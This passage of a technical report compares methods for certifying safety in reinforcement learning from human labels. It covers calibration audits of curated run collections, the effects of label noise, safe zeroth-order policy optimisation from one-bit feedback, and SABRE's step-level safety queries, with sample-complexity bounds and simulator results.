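| Car Goal 1 | 17% | 33% | 13% | 318 |
| HalfCheetah | 19% | 24% | 20% | 501 |
| Car Goal 2 | 21% | 16% | 13% | 1,064 |
| Swimmer | 24% | 10% | 3% | over 3,200 |
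| Point Goal 2 | over 25% | 5% | 100% | never |
| Ant | over 25% | 0.4% | 100% | never |
| Hopper | over 25% | 0% | – | never |

On Ant, the method correctly refused to issue a certificate in almost every case, but the few it issued were all false. An engineer should therefore trust a certificate less on a task where certificates are rare. The method can estimate how often it issues certificates from the labels it already has, although the estimate tends to be too high when the true rate is very low.

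In the main experiments, the method issued certificates on four of 15 tasks. Loosening α to 40% produced certificates on eight of the nine tasks in the table, and tightening it to 5% produced none. Even if every labelled run in the selection is safe, certifying 5% at the same δ requires 45 of them, and certifying 1% requires 230. Since the top 15% of runs receives only about 15% of the labels, the full calibration sample would need about 300 labelled runs to certify 5% and 1,500 to certify 1%.

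### A certified data set is not a certified policy

The policies stayed within the cost limit on 12 of the 15 tasks, including all four with certificates. A policy that copied only truly safe runs did equally well, but it needed a label for every run in the collection, whereas 200 labels covered 5% to 22% of the runs.

Like PreSa's guarantee, the certificate covers recorded behaviour, not the trained policy. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, yet the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a limit of 20. Even policies that copied only truly safe runs exceeded the limit on three of 20 tasks.

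Certifying the policy requires running it. The researchers labelled 100 test runs per policy as within the limit or over it and pooled the results across the 15 tasks. With 90% confidence, a run had at most a 22% chance of exceeding the limit, compared with 63% for policies that copied the whole collection.

### Could the 200 labels train a classifier instead?

The researchers also used the 200 labels to train a classifier, which then chose the runs to copy. The resulting policies were safe on 11 tasks, compared with 12 for the method with preferences. With 50, 100 and 400 labels, the classifier's policies were safe on 11, 12 and 13 tasks. Replacing the yes-or-no labels with numerical costs for the same 200 runs produced policies that were safe on 12 tasks, so knowing how far a run exceeded the limit added little.

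Labels used to train a classifier can't also audit its selection, since the classifier may have memorised them, but an engineer can split the labels between the two uses. With 100 labels for training and 100 for the audit, the classifier's selection was certified in 9% of runs, compared with 11% for the method with preferences. On these tasks, adding 1,000 comparisons produced about one more safe task and hardly any more certificates. The comparisons might help more where danger is harder to recognise than in these simulators.

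### When the calibration labels are wrong

*Certified Safety Curation* takes all its calibration labels from the benchmark's true cost and doesn't test errors in them. The flip formula from the start of the report shows what random errors would do. If raters flip 10% of labels, a selection with an unsafe share u appears to have an unsafe share of 0.8 × u + 0.1. The audit then tests that apparent share. For a large selection, this gives:

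| Flip rate | Largest true unsafe share consistent with an apparent 25% | Chance that a flawless selection passes with 30 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 100% |
| 10% | 19% | 82% |
| 20% | 8% | 26% |
| 25% | 0% | 10% |

Random flips therefore make the audit stricter and eventually useless, but not unsafe. Experiments on related methods show the same pattern. *SCOPE* (2026) calibrates when to accept a language model's judgement of which of two answers is better. Flipping up to 20% of its calibration labels never pushed the error rate above the 10% target, although at 20% many versions accepted almost nothing. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that noisy calibration labels usually make error guarantees more conservative, with exceptions when the noise is adversarial.

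Rater errors that correlate with reward can invalidate the certificate. The raters in the earlier example call the fast scraped drive unsafe 40% of the time and the slow clean one unsafe 60% of the time. If a selection contains only fast drives and half of them include a scrape, these raters will label 20% of it unsafe. The audit certifies this selection about a quarter of the time with 30 labels and about three quarters of the time with 300, because the larger sample estimates the incorrect 20% figure more precisely. A selection of slow clean drives would almost never pass.

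The method's next step could make this worse. Once it has a certificate, it can discard the lower-reward half of the selection, on the assumption that the rest is clean. When the researchers did this on Hopper without a certificate, the average cost reached 82 against a limit of 20.

The four certificates in the main experiments rested on only 28 to 42 labels each, though, so an expert could review every run frame by frame or check it against contact sensor readings. The review should include the runs labelled safe, because the missed scrapes are among them.

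### Keeping every training policy safe

When an agent learns by practising, the usual Lagrangian method reacts only after the policy has broken the limit. Chen and colleagues (November 2026) instead require every policy the agent tries during training to meet the limit. The limit still applies to average harm, not to single runs.

Their method learns from the three yes-or-no questions described at the start of the report. Each question has its own job:

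- "Which run is more helpful?" shows which changes to the policy raise the reward.
- "Which run is less harmful?" shows which changes bring the policy closer to the limit.
- "Is this run acceptable?" shows how far the policy is from the limit now.

The method is called "zeroth-order" because it needs no formula for the slope of the reward or cost. It nudges the policy's parameters in a random direction, then generates one run from the old policy and one from the nudged policy. Evaluators compare the two runs, and the method combines many comparisons to estimate the best direction.

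To stay inside the limit, the method maximises:

R(π) + η × log(b − C(π))

b − C(π) is the safety margin, and η is a small constant. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without bound, so the objective pushes the policy away from the limit before the policy reaches it. The method also uses a deliberately low estimate of the margin and takes steps small enough that no update can use up more than half of the margin. Training must start from a policy already known to be safe.

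### Why near-unanimous answers are hard to use

The method needs the size of the margin, but evaluators say only "acceptable" or "unacceptable". If a share p of them call a run acceptable, inverting the sigmoid gives the run's margin:

margin = log(p / (1 − p))

The slope of this inverse link function is 1 / (p × (1 − p)), which grows rapidly as p approaches 0 or 1. The estimated margin is 3.9 if 98 of 100 evaluators accept a run, 4.6 if 99 do, and infinite if all 100 do. The table shows how many evaluators are needed to estimate the margin with a standard error of about 0.2.

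| Share who say "acceptable" | Margin | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 278 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2,525 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 25,025 |

When labellers agree about a run, its cost is therefore hard to measure, even though the run is easy to classify. Chen and colleagues avoid infinite estimates by assuming a largest possible margin and extending the curve beyond it as a straight line. In their formulation, the largest margin is 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied to each later step. The slope at that point can still be enormous. It is about 790 when γ is 0.85, as in one of their experiments, and about 10⁴³ when γ is 0.99. The number of runs that the proof requires grows with the square of this slope, although the slope is treated as a constant in the published growth rates.

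### The price of one-bit answers

Let ε be the permitted shortfall in reward and d the number of parameters in the policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Chen and colleagues prove that their method needs at most:

runs: 1/ε⁶ + d³/ε⁵

human judgements: 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷

The leading term in the number of judgements is a product of three factors. Training takes about 1/ε² updates, each update uses 1/ε⁴ runs to measure the margin, and each run needs 1/ε² evaluators. The middle factor is the largest because the best policies often lie close to the limit. There the margin can shrink to about the size of ε, and the method divides by it, which magnifies any error in measuring it. The method must therefore measure the margin to within about ε². Averaging reduces errors only with the square root of the number of runs, so this precision takes about 1/ε⁴ runs.

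Halving ε multiplies the leading term by 64 for runs and by 256 for judgements. These terms don't depend on d, but they dominate only when ε is tiny. For a policy with eight parameters, the d⁵/ε⁷ term in the bound on judgements is larger until ε falls below about 0.00003. Above that value, halving ε multiplies the judgements by about 128, and doubling the number of parameters multiplies them by 32.

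These bounds are upper limits, but the experiments also used many answers. In a test on a language model with eight trainable parameters, 256 simulated evaluators answered each question about 1,024 single responses and 512 pairs in each of 300 updates. With one harm constraint, that comes to about 157 million answers.

The researchers estimated that the method kept every training policy within the limit. It also raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. The Lagrangian-style method of Liu, Kline and Wei reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its training policies exceeded the limit.

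The simulated evaluators disagreed exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Extra label flips would distort the margin, and the method's allowance for sampling error wouldn't correct this. For example, a policy with nine runs at a margin of 0.5 and one at −5 has an average margin of −0.05, which breaks the limit. If evaluators flip 10% of their answers, the average appears to be +0.14, within the limit, because the flips shrink the one severe violation far more than the nine small margins. Evaluators who excuse scrapes on fast drives would also make the margin look larger than it is.

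### When the learner can observe the cost

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues proved a much lower bound for learning with a known cost function. For S states, A actions and runs of H steps, and again leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs:

small violations allowed: S × A × H³ / ε² runs

no violations allowed: S × A × H⁵ / (ε² × ζ²) runs

Halving ε now multiplies the number of runs by four. In the first case, the final policy may exceed the cost limit by ε, and the bound matches the best possible bound for learning without a safety constraint. In the second case, ζ is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. If even that policy barely meets the limit, as on a very icy road, ζ is small and learning needs many more runs. Reducing ζ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by 100.

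The difference between 1/ε² and 1/ε⁸ doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback on the number of samples, because the settings differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues guarantee the safety of the policy that the algorithm returns, not of every policy it tries along the way, and they assume a finite table of states and actions with no adjustable policy parameters. A fairer comparison for Chen and colleagues' method is an earlier one that also keeps its successive policies safe but observes rewards and costs directly. According to Chen and colleagues, the earlier method needs about 1/ε⁶ runs, the same leading rate as their own. By that comparison, replacing measurements with one-bit answers adds a factor of 1/ε², the number of evaluators per run.

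### Labelling single steps

One-bit answers are much cheaper when they locate the danger and contain no errors. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, study a learner that can ask whether a particular action in a particular state is safe. The agent must never take an unsafe action, even during training. Their algorithm, SABRE, relies on several assumptions:

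- The labeller never makes a mistake.
- The true safety rule belongs to a known set of candidate rules.
- The agent knows one policy that is always safe, such as standing still.
- A standard learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward while trying only policies from a permitted set.
- The environment and the candidate rules are simple enough, by technical measures, for disagreement between the rules to shrink steadily.

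SABRE keeps every candidate rule that agrees with the labels so far. It lets the agent take an action only if the action is safe under all the remaining rules, and it requests a label only where those rules disagree. For example, suppose the candidates are all possible speed limits on a bend. If the labeller has called 40 safe and 80 unsafe, only the speeds between them are in doubt. A label of "safe" for 60 removes every limit below 60, and the agent may then drive at up to 60.

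The labeller can judge any action available in a state the agent has visited, so the agent can get this label without driving at 60. To find informative states, SABRE first rewards the agent for reaching states where the candidate rules disagree, then trains it on the real task.

The bound on labels grows with log(1/ε), where ε is again the shortfall in reward. Reducing ε from 10% to 5% raises this bound by about 30%, while the bound on runs at least doubles. The bound on labels also grows with the number of actions, the square of the run's length and the complexity of the candidate rules. In a small simulated test, SABRE used labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, took no unsafe actions and learned a nearly optimal policy.

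Single-step questions may also help raters separate danger from poor performance, because a rater judging one action doesn't see whether the whole run was slow or successful. Bennett and colleagues did not test this with people.

The low label count depends heavily on the labels being correct. If the true limit on the bend is 60 and the labeller calls 70 safe, SABRE discards the true rule. All the remaining rules then classify 65 as safe, so the agent may drive at 65 and SABRE will never query that speed. If the labeller instead calls 50 unsafe, the agent will never learn that it may drive at 55.

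Repeated labelling can correct random mistakes with a moderate number of extra labels. With a 10% error rate, 100 single labels will almost certainly include an error. If nine people answer each question independently and the majority decides, the chance that all 100 answers are right rises to about 91%, but this takes 900 labels. Repeated labelling can't correct a mistake that most raters share, and SABRE would treat their wrong answer as certain.
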